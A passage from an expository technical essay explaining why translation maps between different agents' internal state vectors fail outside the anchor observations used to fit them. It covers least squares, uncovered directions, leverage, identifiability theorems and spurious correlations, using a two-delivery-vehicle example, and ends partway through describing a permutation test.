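# Why translation maps between agents' internal models fail outside the observations they were fitted on

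## Translation maps and the observations they are fitted on

A translation map is a function that takes the internal state of one agent and returns the corresponding internal state of another. An agent is anything that takes in observations and keeps an internal record of them, such as an image classifier, a language model, a delivery van or a person. Two agents can record the same situation in completely different numbers. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers of comparable accuracy. One encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers that begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. The other uses 2,048 numbers that begin −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Both encodings are valid, but neither network can use the other's without translation.

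If two networks have processed the same photographs, an engineer can compare the lists of numbers they produce for each photograph and look for a rule that turns one list into the other. Engineers find such rules surprisingly often, and many are as simple as a single matrix. The rule also produces a list for situations outside the ones both networks have processed, but that list can be badly wrong even though it looks like any other.

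### The set-up, with two delivery vehicles

Call the agents A and B. A is the source agent, whose internal state needs translating, and B is the target agent, into whose terms the translation goes. Each has an encoder, a function that turns an observation x into a state vector, the list of numbers by which the agent internally represents the situation. Write f_A(x) for A's state vector and f_B(x) for B's. The two need not have the same length. A translation map T should then satisfy

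T(f_A(x)) ≈ f_B(x)

for every x that anyone cares about. Engineers can only check this on shared observations, meaning situations that both agents have observed and whose two state vectors someone can pair. A pair that goes into fitting the map is an anchor, and the region that the anchors cover is the map's support.

The two halves of a pair don't have to come from the same observation. Maiorca also allows a photograph paired with its caption, or a sentence with its translation, but ranks these as weaker than running the identical item through both encoders. Using identical items is easy when both networks accept the same kind of input, but when they don't, it can be quite unclear where the pairs should come from.

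Suppose two delivery vehicles, A and B, each have a state vector whose three coordinates are speed, distance to the nearest obstacle, and road grip. Each coordinate is a deviation from normal, so (0, 0, 0) is an uneventful stretch of road and a negative third coordinate means less grip than usual. Different companies built the vehicles and trained their networks separately, so the same moment on the same road gives different numbers in A and in B. The operator has 100 anchors, all from ordinary roads.

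Engineers face the same problem as in this toy example, but with vectors much longer than three numbers. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what their sensors pick up, even though they may carry different sensors and run different networks. *CoDS* (2025) describes how the resulting features differ in both dimension and distribution. One family of remedies, which *GT-Space* (2026) calls interpreter-based, projects the features a vehicle receives into that vehicle's own feature space. This projection is a translation map, though it isn't called one.

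### Fitting the map

The simplest method is least squares. Start with speed alone and only three anchors. Suppose A's speed coordinate was 1, 2 and −1, and B's at the same three moments was 2.1, 3.9 and −2.0. The engineer wants one number w such that w times A's value lands close to B's. Least squares picks the w that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible, and the formula for it is

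w = Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ aᵢ²

which here gives 11.9 / 6, or about 1.98. This w misses every anchor slightly, the worst by about 0.12. B's speed scale is roughly double A's, and the fit has found that.

With all three coordinates, w becomes a matrix W with nine entries, and the engineer minimises

Σ ‖bᵢ − W aᵢ‖²

over the anchors, where aᵢ = f_A(xᵢ) and bᵢ = f_B(xᵢ). The solution is W = (Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹, provided the second bracket has an inverse. A hundred anchors supply 300 equations for nine unknowns, which looks like plenty.

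In their 2023 workshop paper *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller use this objective to connect separately trained image networks. It is still the usual starting point at much larger scale. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) first fits its maps between language models by closed-form least squares on 500 prompts, then refines them by further training.

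There are other forms. An affine map adds a constant shift, T(a) = Wa + c, which matters when the two agents put their zero in different places. An orthogonal map only rotates or reflects, so it preserves all distances, and engineers fit it by what they call the Procrustes method. A nonlinear map is usually a small neural network; *BridgeKV* (2026) gives the motive for using one, which is that a single linear projection cannot correct nonlinear mismatches between source and target. (Which of these holds up best away from the anchors is a separate question from which fits them best.)

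Relative representations work differently enough to need more than a sentence. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed describing a state by its similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = (sim(f(x), f(x₁)), …, sim(f(x), f(xₙ)))

With 100 anchors, a moment on the road becomes 100 similarity scores. Vehicles A and B each compute the scores from their own vectors, without a fitted matrix between them. The scores agree to the extent that the two agents arrange situations alike. For sim, the paper uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space doesn't change it. Shifting the space does, so the method relies on both spaces being centred.

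Moschella and colleagues took two models that represent English words as vectors, picked 300 words at random as anchors, and compared the models on about 20,000 words. In the original coordinates, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word was about 0.01, so the vectors were practically unrelated. In the relative coordinates, it was 0.86. However, the relative scores are in neither agent's native format. B's braking system takes three numbers as input, so someone would have to train a new one to accept 100.

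### What the maps are used for

One use of translation maps is to join parts of different models. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, connect the early layers of one large vision model to the later layers of another through a small "stitch layer", and train only that layer. This saves resources when a system needs two vision models, because they can share most of their layers. In one configuration with 22 shared layers, the system kept 45% of the benefit of adding the second model while using 4.3% more resources than a single model, compared with 100% more for running both in full.

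Translation maps are also used to move features between language models. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's state space. They can use the direction as a probe to detect whether the concept is present, or add it to the state to steer the model towards the concept. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted affine maps from a small language model to a larger one of the same family and used them to transfer steering directions. In one of their examples, a direction from the small model makes the large one drift into writing about dogs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that change the language a model replies in. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between, so an average over languages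 would have been misleading.

Translation maps are also used for communication between language models. When one model takes over a conversation from another, it normally has to re-read the whole history. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, instead translate the first model's cache, the store it builds up as it reads, into the second model's format. At 64,000 tokens of history, the second model began to answer 18.7 and 46.8 times sooner in the two directions they timed. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies the same idea to a sender and a receiver that each hold part of the information. This work is still research, and according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), the agents in every deployed multi-agent system of this kind still exchange ordinary text.

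The last use is reading a model in human terms. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations (its state vectors) into English sentences. Anthropic, which published the paper, has used the method to audit its Claude models before release. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. A map from an AI system's internal state to answers a human understands is called a reporter.

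Unlike in the other uses, there are no pairs to fit on when reading a model this way, because nobody has the correct English sentence for a given activation. Anthropic instead uses a second model to rebuild the activation from the sentence, and scores the sentence by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares vectors with vectors. The published systems recover about 0.6 to 0.8 of the activation, but that figure doesn't measure whether the description is true.

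### Shared and unshared experience

In the vehicle example, any situation falls into one of four groups, depending on which vehicles have been through it and what the operator has on file.

1. Both vehicles have been through it, and someone has paired the two state vectors.
2. Both have been through it, but nobody has paired the vectors. A crossed some wet cobbles in March and B crossed them in May, and no log connects the two.
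3. Only one of them has been through it. A has driven on black ice, while B works in a warm city.
4. Neither has been through it.

The anchors are direct evidence only about paired situations. Applying the map to the other three groups requires assuming that the same relation between A's numbers and B's holds there.

That assumption has some support for situations that both agents know but nobody has paired. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted affine maps between three language models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The maps weren't fitted on texts about those concepts, though the models had presumably been trained on many similar ones. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering directions kept less than the probes did in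 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. So a map can work beyond its anchors, and how far may depend on what its output is used for.

A translation map can even be fitted without pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for models that turn texts into vectors. For one pair of models, the correct text was the closest match to the translated vector 99% of the time. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same with a linear map. Both methods match the overall shape of one cloud of vectors to that of the other. They need both agents to have made similar observations, and as Maiorca points out, they need stronger assumptions about geometry than paired methods do.

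Black ice is harder because A has state vectors for it and B has none, so there is no cloud on B's side to match. One could play A's recording through B's encoder, if B's sensors would accept it, and f_B would return a vector, as it does for any input. But B's network never learned anything from ice, so even this "correct" vector may not make B slow down. Unfortunately, a translation would be most useful here, since A has met something that B hasn't. If neither vehicle has been through a situation, A's encoder is already extrapolating before the map is applied.

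The map need not fail in all three of the unpaired groups, because its accuracy depends on where a state vector lies relative to the anchors. Suppose only A has driven down a certain quiet street, but the state vectors from that street lie among the anchors, well inside the support. T will probably translate them accurately. The agents' driving histories matter because they determine which regions have anchors. Bello and colleagues build a similar limit into their hypothesis. They propose an affine map between two models trained on the same data, but only for inputs with the same coverage as that data.

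### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong translation that looks like an ordinary one and triggers no error. Translation maps are prone to silent failures because a matrix turns any three numbers into three numbers, however far the input is from the observations used to fit it. A dictionary, by contrast, has no entry for a missing word, so the reader can see that the lookup failed. In the speed example, the anchors ran from −1 to 2, but the fitted w of 1.98 still turns a speed deviation of 40 into about 79.

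Suppose A slides onto black ice and its state vector is (0, 0, −6). The operator's system multiplies this vector by W and sends B the result, say (0, 0, 0). That is a valid state vector for B and represents an uneventful stretch of road, so B drives on at its usual speed.

When the map fails on ice, its output doesn't show the failure. During fitting, the engineer could measure the error as the distance between W aᵢ and bᵢ, because bᵢ had been recorded. On the ice there is no b to compare with, and if B's own state vector for that moment existed, nobody would need the translation. Other kinds of map have the same problem. A neural network also returns a vector for any input, and a relative representation gives an icy state a similarity to every dry-road anchor. An engineer can run a separate check alongside the map, but the check has to rely on something other than the map's output.

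A general score for translation quality can also miss failures. Kvedaras and Rasymas judge a translated cache mainly by how closely the receiving model's next-word predictions from that cache match the ones it makes from its own. They report a case where this measure alone would have hidden a failure, so they always pair it with tests on actual tasks.

Anthropic reports failures of this kind in its English readouts. One explanation included the false claim that the model's input text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". The claim was as fluent as a true one, but researchers caught the error because they had the original text. They have no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning, so they look for recurring themes in the explanations and try to corroborate them by independent methods.

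## What the shared observations leave undetermined

The map that turned black ice into an uneventful stretch of road may have fitted all 100 anchors perfectly. Anchors determine a linear map only along the directions in which they vary. Along other directions, the map can behave in any way and still fit the anchors perfectly.

### Directions that no anchor covers

Suppose that grip was exactly normal at all 100 anchors, so that every aᵢ has the form (speed, distance, 0). Take any matrix N whose first two columns contain only zeros. Then Naᵢ = 0 for every anchor, because the third column of N only ever multiplies the zero in third place. It follows that

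(W + N)aᵢ = Waᵢ + Naᵢ = Waᵢ

so W + N fits the anchors exactly as well as W does, and the third column of the map can be anything. Now let vehicle A reach a slippery road with state vector (0, 0, −3).

| Third column of the map | Vector that B receives | Meaning in B's terms |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −3) | slippery road |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | uneventful road |
| (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 3) | unusually good grip |
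| (1, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 0) | normal grip, low speed |

All four maps fit the anchors equally well. The 300 equations that looked like plenty for nine unknowns determine six of them and don't involve the other three. In the least-squares formula, the symptom is that Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ has no inverse. Software often carries on regardless and returns the solution with the smallest entries. Here that solution has a third column of zeros, so B receives "uneventful road". (Regularisation makes a similar choice by penalising large entries, and requiring an orthogonal map would exclude some candidates, but in both cases the engineer's assumption fills the gap.)

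The same counting works in any number of dimensions. If the source's state vectors have d numbers, the target's have m, and the anchors span only r of the d directions, then m(d − r) entries of the map are free. Maiorca's two image classifiers had state vectors of 512 and 2,048 numbers. With 300 anchors, a linear map from the first to the second would have at least 212 directions that the anchors don't span, and so at least 434,176 free entries.

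Holding out some of the data at random, the usual way to check a fitted model, cannot distinguish W from W + N. If an engineer fits on 80 anchors and measures the error on the other 20, those 20 also come from ordinary roads with a grip of zero. N therefore sends them to zero too, and W and W + N get identical scores on every one. Another hundred thousand ordinary anchors would give the same result. The two maps differ only on inputs with abnormal grip, so only those inputs can distinguish them.

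### A 99.5% fit that leaves out grip

Real grip is never exactly constant. Suppose its variance over the anchors is 0.01, compared with 1 for both speed and distance, so grip typically differs from normal by about 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that B's coordinates now equal A's. The correct map is then the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Compare it with a map that copies speed and distance but always sets grip to zero. On the anchors, this map misses only the variation in grip, which is 0.01 out of a total variance of 2.01. The share of variance it explains is

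1 − 0.01/2.01 ≈ 0.995

or 99.5%. On a road where grip is −3, it returns (0, 0, 0), which means normal grip. The miss there is 3, about thirty times the typical miss on an anchor.

With perfect recordings, least squares would not choose this map, because even slight variation in grip determines the third column. But engineers often discard low-variance directions before fitting. Most of the variation in a neural network's state vectors tends to lie in relatively few directions, and many of the others hold mostly noise, which can produce spuriously high correlations. For this reason, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) keep only the strongest directions when they compare networks in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. If engineers applied the same rule to the two vehicles, they would discard grip along with the noise.

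Noise also makes the two maps harder to tell apart by their scores. Suppose each coordinate B records has a random error of about 0.1. The identity then explains 98.5% of the variance in B's recordings and the map without grip explains 98.0%, a difference few people would call off a deployment over.

### Leverage

Recording noise also causes error in the fitted map, and this error is larger in some directions than in others. If we fit one coordinate at a time, as in the speed example, and each bᵢ carries independent noise with variance σ², the error in the fitted coefficient w has variance σ² / Σ aᵢ². Over the 100 anchors, Σ aᵢ² is 100 × 1 = 100 for speed but only 100 × 0.01 = 1 for grip, so the error variance is σ²/100 for the speed coefficient and σ² for the grip coefficient. Translating a grip of −3 multiplies the coefficient's error by −3, and therefore its variance by 9.

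For all three coordinates together, the variance of each translated number is

σ² × z′(X′X)⁻¹z

Here z is the query's state vector, X is the matrix whose rows are the anchors' source vectors, and the prime marks a transpose. X′X equals the Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ in the least-squares formula. The factor that multiplies σ² is the leverage of z, which measures how far the query lies from the anchors in directions they cover poorly.

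In the example, the coordinates average zero over the anchors and are uncorrelated, so X′X is a matrix with 100, 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The leverage is then

z₁²/100 + z₂²/100 + z₃²/1

For an average anchor, the squared coordinates are 1, 1 and 0.01, and each contributes 0.01 to the leverage, for a total of 0.03. For the slippery road, the leverage is (−3)²/1 = 9, so the noise in that translation has 300 times the variance it has at an average anchor, or about 17 times the standard deviation. A speed of −3 on an otherwise normal road would have a leverage of only 0.09. The points (−3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −3) are equally far from the origin, but leverage depends on the size of each deviation relative to how much the anchors vary in that direction.

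*The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) shows that the leverages of the data points used in a fit always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of fitted coefficients. With three coefficients per output and 100 anchors, the average leverage has to be 3/100, or 0.03. A new query's leverage can exceed 1 because the query played no part in the fit. The documentation for the statistics package JMP, *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), applies the same formula to new points to warn of extrapolation.

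A query can have high leverage without an extreme value in any coordinate. Hoaglin and Welsch give the example of ten wooden beams, described by specific gravity and moisture content. Most of the light beams were moist and most of the dense ones dry. Beam 4 was fairly light but dry. Neither value was the most extreme in the set, but its leverage was 0.60, the highest of the ten and twice the average. For the vehicles, high speed and a close obstacle might each be common among the anchors even though they almost never occur together.

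Collecting more of the same anchors reduces leverage slowly. The operator would need about 30,000 ordinary anchors instead of 100 to bring the slippery road's leverage down to 0.03. A random hold-out would not reveal this. With 100 anchors, the squared difference between the translation and B's recording would average about 1.04σ² on held-out anchors, nearly all of it noise in the recording, compared with 10σ² on the slippery road.

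A translation with high leverage can still be accurate if σ is small. If σ is 0.1, a leverage of 9 gives a standard deviation of 0.3, so B would receive a grip of roughly −3 ± 0.3 and could brake in time. If σ is 1, the same leverage gives a standard deviation of 3, and the value for normal grip is within one standard deviation of the true value. Both figures assume that the relation between A's and B's grip stays linear down to −3. The anchors provide little evidence for this because nearly all of them have a grip between −0.3 and 0.3.

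### Nonlinear maps

If T is linear, an anchor at a speed of 2 also constrains the translation at a speed of 40, because a linear map has to treat the second speed as twenty times the first. If T doesn't have to be linear, an engineer can add to it any function h that is zero at every anchor without changing the fit. The function h can take any value between the anchors and beyond them, including in directions where the anchors vary a great deal.

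It doesn't need to be a strange function either. Take the grip coordinate and replace the correct rule T(g) = g with

T(g) = g − g³/9

At a typical anchor, where g is 0.1, the two rules differ by about 0.0001. At 0.3 they differ by 0.003, which is still far less than any realistic recording noise. At g = −3, the new rule gives −3 + 3 = 0, which is normal grip. With a plus sign instead, it would give −6. Leverage can't detect this, because its formula describes noise in the fitted coefficients of a linear map and assumes that the map is linear.

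Assuming that the map is smooth may not be enough to exclude such cases. Suppose the translated grip can never change faster than the original grip, and the anchors establish that −0.3 translates to −0.3. The query at −3 is 2.7 lower, so its translation could lie anywhere from −3.0 to 2.4. That range includes the correct answer, but also values that would mean better grip than normal. The anchors don't determine the translation here, so the value a neural network returns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

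### When two networks must agree up to a linear map

An engineer who extrapolates with a linear map needs reason to think the true relation is linear. The best-developed argument for linearity comes from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Roeder and colleagues consider models that turn an input x into a state vector f(x) of M numbers, assign a vector g(y) to each possible answer y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers and language models have this form, with f(x) the state vector just before the final layer. In a language model, the answers are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

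They prove that if two such models assign identical probabilities, and a condition called diversity holds, then their state vectors agree up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x). Identical probabilities make this number equal in both models, so every pair of answers yields one linear equation that links A's state vector to B's. Stack M of these equations, with the difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L for each model:

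L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x)

If L_A and L_B are invertible, then f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀ f_A(x). Neither L_A nor L_B depends on x, so the same matrix works for every input on which the two models agree.

Diversity is the requirement that those inverses exist. This takes M linearly independent difference vectors, so there must be at least M + 1 possible answers. If the two vehicles' networks only chose between "brake" and "don't brake", there would be only one equation, and three coordinates need three. Language models usually have more than enough possible answers. For example, the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 numbers in its last state vector and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The condition requires variety in the possible answers, not in the situations.

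The other assumption is that the two models assign the same probabilities, and the equations hold at an input x only if this is true at that x. Roeder and colleagues derive the equations for inputs that the data distribution contains. If A has trained on black ice and B hasn't, there is no reason to expect their probabilities to match on ice, and without that match the argument doesn't apply there. So linearity is guaranteed roughly as far as the agents' shared experience extends. Even within that range, an engineer still has to find the matrix, either from anchors that span all M directions or from the two models' final layers.

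The theorem also applies only in the limit of unlimited data and perfect convergence, and only to the last state vector in models of equal M. Roeder and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the linear relation. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last-layer state vectors were closer to a linear relation than those from three earlier layers. In a set of small image networks, the linear relation grew stronger with more training data and with more hidden units. These experiments support the theorem only on data like the training data.

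In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) studied language models from different developers and noted that the theorem guarantees nothing when architectures, objectives or data distributions differ. They found that affine maps between such models worked only in the final one or two layers. A good linear fit between the final layers of two networks is therefore poor evidence about their earlier layers.

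Models with the same architecture and training recipe can still place concepts differently if their training data differ. For *Double Trouble* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small language models this way, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted orthogonal maps between models on 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual and English-only models disagreed more than English-only models with different random starting points did, though some of the uncertainty intervals were wide. A map that fitted the common words well did not determine where the other concepts belonged, even though both models had learned English.

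### Nearly equal outputs

No two separately trained models have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs do not, in general, guarantee that the models' state vectors are close to linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the same family of models. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the data. For any positive level of KL divergence, however small, some pair of models stays below it but has state vectors that are far from any linear relation. The result requires at least M + 1 possible answers, so it applies to models that meet the diversity condition.

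Their construction starts with a classifier whose inputs form clusters, one per label, each lying in the direction of that label's vector g(y). The second classifier has the same clusters in a different order, and each label's vector moves with its cluster. The order can be chosen so that no linear map undoes the change. Then they lengthen all the label vectors, which makes both classifiers assign a probability close to 1 to the same label for each input. KL divergence gives little weight to differences between very small probabilities, so the divergence between the two classifiers shrinks towards zero. In their simulation it fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the state vectors never rose above 0.001, even after the best linear alignment.

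In the vehicle example, the neglected disagreements are the ones that matter, because the linear relation depends on the logarithms of small probabilities. On ordinary roads, one network might give "emergency stop" a probability of one in ten thousand, while the other gives it one in a billion. Almost no measure of everyday performance would detect the difference, but the logarithms of these probabilities reflect where each network places an ordinary road relative to an emergency.

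Experiments show that trained networks can perform equally well while arranging the same classes differently, which is a weaker point than the theorem's. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional state vectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their correlation after alignment was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they weren't close in the theorem's sense. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and in separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks became more alike.

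Nielsen and colleagues also bound how much two models' state vectors can differ. They use a stricter distance between models, which compares log-probabilities so that disagreements about unlikely answers count. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their state vectors, after a suitable transformation and on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the state vector. This bound excludes something only if ε is below 1/(2M). For the CIFAR-10 networks, where M = 2, that threshold is 0.25, and the pair above was about 1.55 apart. For the smallest GPT-2, where M = 768, it is about 0.00065. The networks that people actually connect are far from meeting this condition.

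When the diversity condition fails, even identical outputs don't fully determine how two models' internal states are related. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop that condition and also allow the two models to have state vectors of different lengths. Identical outputs then guarantee a linear relation only within the subspaces that affect the answer probabilities. The other components can differ in any way, including nonlinearly, without changing any output. A network might track grip in such a component, and no comparison of its answers would show how.

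### States with no counterpart

In the cases so far, a correct translation existed but the anchors did not determine it. Translation can also fail because the target agent does not represent the state. B may have no coordinate for grip, or may have learned to treat icy and dry roads alike. In either case, no vector in B's format means "ice", so no map can produce one.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two models that give the same answers, one with three-dimensional state vectors and the other with two-dimensional ones. Any linear map from three dimensions to two must send at least one direction to zero, so some states that differ in the first model become identical in the second. If that direction is grip, the map sends (0, 0, −3) and (0, 0, 0) to the same vector. A nonlinear map could encode the extra information in small changes to the other coordinates, but B's braking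 system never learned to use information encoded this way.

If B's encoder returns the same vector for ice and for a dry road, a map that sends ice to that vector has zero error, but B still doesn't slow down. Adding icy anchors would help if the map were undetermined, but here it would only produce the same useless translation. B would need new training, or a translation into something it already responds to, such as a slow vehicle ahead, which is false but makes it brake.

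An engineer with recordings from A that B's sensors could have made can often tell which failure occurred by playing B several that differ only in grip. If neither B's state vector nor its driving changes, B has no counterpart for grip. If the state vector changes but the driving doesn't, B registers a difference that it never learned to use.

Information can also be missing from the source model. Gorbett and Jana translated the last state vectors of one language model into another's format and used the second model's final layer to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger model, scored 70% on its own, and its translated states scored 69% through the final layer of the weaker Llama3.2-1B. In the other direction, the weaker model's translated states scored 28%, little better than guessing among four options. Gorbett and Jana attribute the asymmetry to the source model's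 limited capacity. That can explain why the score stayed far below 70%, since no map can add knowledge that the source lacks, but not why it fell below the 42% that the weaker model scored through its own final layer. The translation seems to have lost some of what the weaker model did represent, though with only 100 questions the size of the loss is uncertain.

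## How narrow anchor sets produce spurious alignment

Alignment is spurious when a map fits the anchors closely but does not preserve meaning. In the earlier vehicle examples, a wrong map could fit well because grip barely varied over the anchors. A wrong map can also fit well when grip varies widely, if another feature always varies with it.

### Features that coincide in the anchors

Suppose vehicle A has one more coordinate, which records whether the road looks wet. To keep things simple, ignore speed and distance, and code "looks wet" and "low grip" as 1 or 0. The operator now has 1,000 anchors. In 200 of them the road looks wet and has low grip, and in the other 800 it looks dry and has normal grip. The map has to predict B's grip coordinate from two of A's:

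B's low grip = u × (A's looks wet) + v × (A's low grip)

The correct map has u = 0 and v = 1. But A's two coordinates are equal at every anchor, so any u and v that add up to 1 fit perfectly. That includes u = 1 and v = 0, a map that uses only appearance. A's coordinates for a diesel spill on a dry road are (0, 1). The correct map sends B a 1, but the appearance map sends B a 0, which means normal grip.

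This is another uncovered direction, but it's harder to spot because each coordinate varies widely and only their difference is constant. Software that returns the solution with the smallest entries would pick u = v = 0.5 and translate the spill as 0.5. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) analyses linear classifiers fitted this way and shows that the error on cases where the coincidence doesn't hold grows with the weight on the coincidental feature.

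When several maps fit the anchors equally well, noise can make least squares favour the wrong one. Suppose A's appearance coordinate is exact, but its grip coordinate has a random error of about 0.3. Rounded to 0 or 1, the grip coordinate would still be right about 95% of the time. But appearance predicts B's grip better at the anchors, so least squares gives u ≈ 1 and v ≈ 0. Leverage barely reveals the problem, because the noise makes A's two coordinates differ a little at every anchor and the formula counts those differences as coverage. The spill's leverage is about 0.011, only twice that of an ordinary wet road.

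Now replace five of the dry anchors with diesel spills. The appearance map gets those five wrong and the other 995 right, so its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. The fault only shows when the engineer splits the errors by group:

| Group | Anchors | Appearance map correct |
|---|---|---|
| looks wet, low grip | 200 | 100% |
| looks dry, normal grip | 795 | 100% |
| looks dry, low grip | 5 | 0% |
| looks wet, normal grip | 0 | unknown |

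The five spills also have little effect on the fit. If A's grip coordinate were exact, they would be enough to determine the correct map. But with the noise above, least squares gives v = 5/(5 + 90), or about 0.05, where 90 is the total squared noise in A's grip coordinate over 1,000 anchors. B therefore still receives almost normal grip for a spill, and it would take 90 spills to raise v to 0.5. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that minimising the average loss gives large groups more influence than small ones.

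In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. Only 56 photographs showed a waterbird on land. On new photographs the network was right 97.3% of the time overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. For a network that classified celebrities' hair colour, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. These networks were classifiers, but engineers usually fit both classifiers and translation maps by minimising an average error. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that a model relies on a coincidence.

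The group errors have to be measured on held-out anchors. Sagawa and colleagues' networks got at least 99.9% of their training examples right even in the worst group, presumably because a large network can memorise 56 birds. A neural translation map could memorise five spills just as easily. But if an engineer holds out two of the five, only three are left to fit the map and two to test it.

Sagawa and colleagues also minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Someone has to define the groups beforehand, so the method helps with diesel spills only if somebody has thought of roads that look dry but are slippery. It also needs examples from each group. No anchor falls in the last row of the table, which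 might be fresh dark asphalt, so the method could not detect that the appearance map would make B brake there for no reason.

Coincidences can also produce spurious alignment in measures that involve no fitted map. Representational similarity analysis, for example, correlates the distances between all pairs of images in one system with the corresponding distances in another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one network on ordinary photographs of ten classes and a second on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, at a position that indicated its class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between the classes in the first network.

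On photographs with the pixel, the two networks were about as similar as two ordinarily trained ones. Without the pixel, the second network classified at chance level and the similarity was low. Similarly, a network that relied entirely on an added patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did.

The researchers engineered this coincidence, and the similarity was much lower when the pixel positions didn't mirror the class distances. A fitted linear map would probably require less engineering. If the ten class averages in one network are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, so it could line up the classes wherever the pixels were. Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural coincidences are likely too, because categories come in hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and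 differ from ships in all three. Changing the images exposed the difference in the researchers' experiments, and the operator could similarly look for roads where appearance doesn't predict grip.

### Too few anchors for the dimension

Wet-looking roads did have low grip in the operator's data, but with too few anchors, a map can fit perfectly even when there is no relation.

An engineer might use 50 anchors to fit a linear map between state vectors of 100 numbers. The map computes each number in B's vector as a weighted sum of A's 100 numbers, so for each one the engineer has 50 equations and 100 unknown weights. If A's 50 vectors are linearly independent, these equations have an exact solution whatever B's values are. A map could fit every anchor without error even if B's vectors were replaced with random numbers, so a perfect fit is no evidence that A and B have anything in common.

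The problem fades gradually as the anchors increase. With d dimensions and n anchors, where n is larger than d, a least-squares map explains on average a share d/n of the variance in random targets. For d = 100, that is 20% with 500 anchors and 1% with 10,000. (The same ratio inflates similarity scores between large networks, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show.)

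Random hold-outs help here, although they were useless against uncovered directions. Suppose A's vectors spread evenly over all 100 directions, and the engineer fits the map with the smallest entries on 40 anchors and tests it on the other 10. The error on the 40 fitting anchors is zero whether B's vectors are an exact rotation of A's or pure noise. On the held-out anchors, the squared error averages 60% of the variance for the rotation, because 40 anchors span only 40 of the 100 directions. For noise, it averages about 168%, which is worse than guessing the mean every time.

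But ten held-out anchors are few, and an error of, say, 90% might be luck. The permutation test estimates how often luck would do as well:

1. Fit the map on 40 anchors and record its error on the other 10.
2. Shuffle the pairing. Keep A's vectors in place and deal B's vectors out to them at random, so that A's vector for one moment goes with B's vector for another.
3. Fit a new map on 40 of the shuffled pairs and record its error on the other 10.
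4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose error was at least as low as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(1 + 999).

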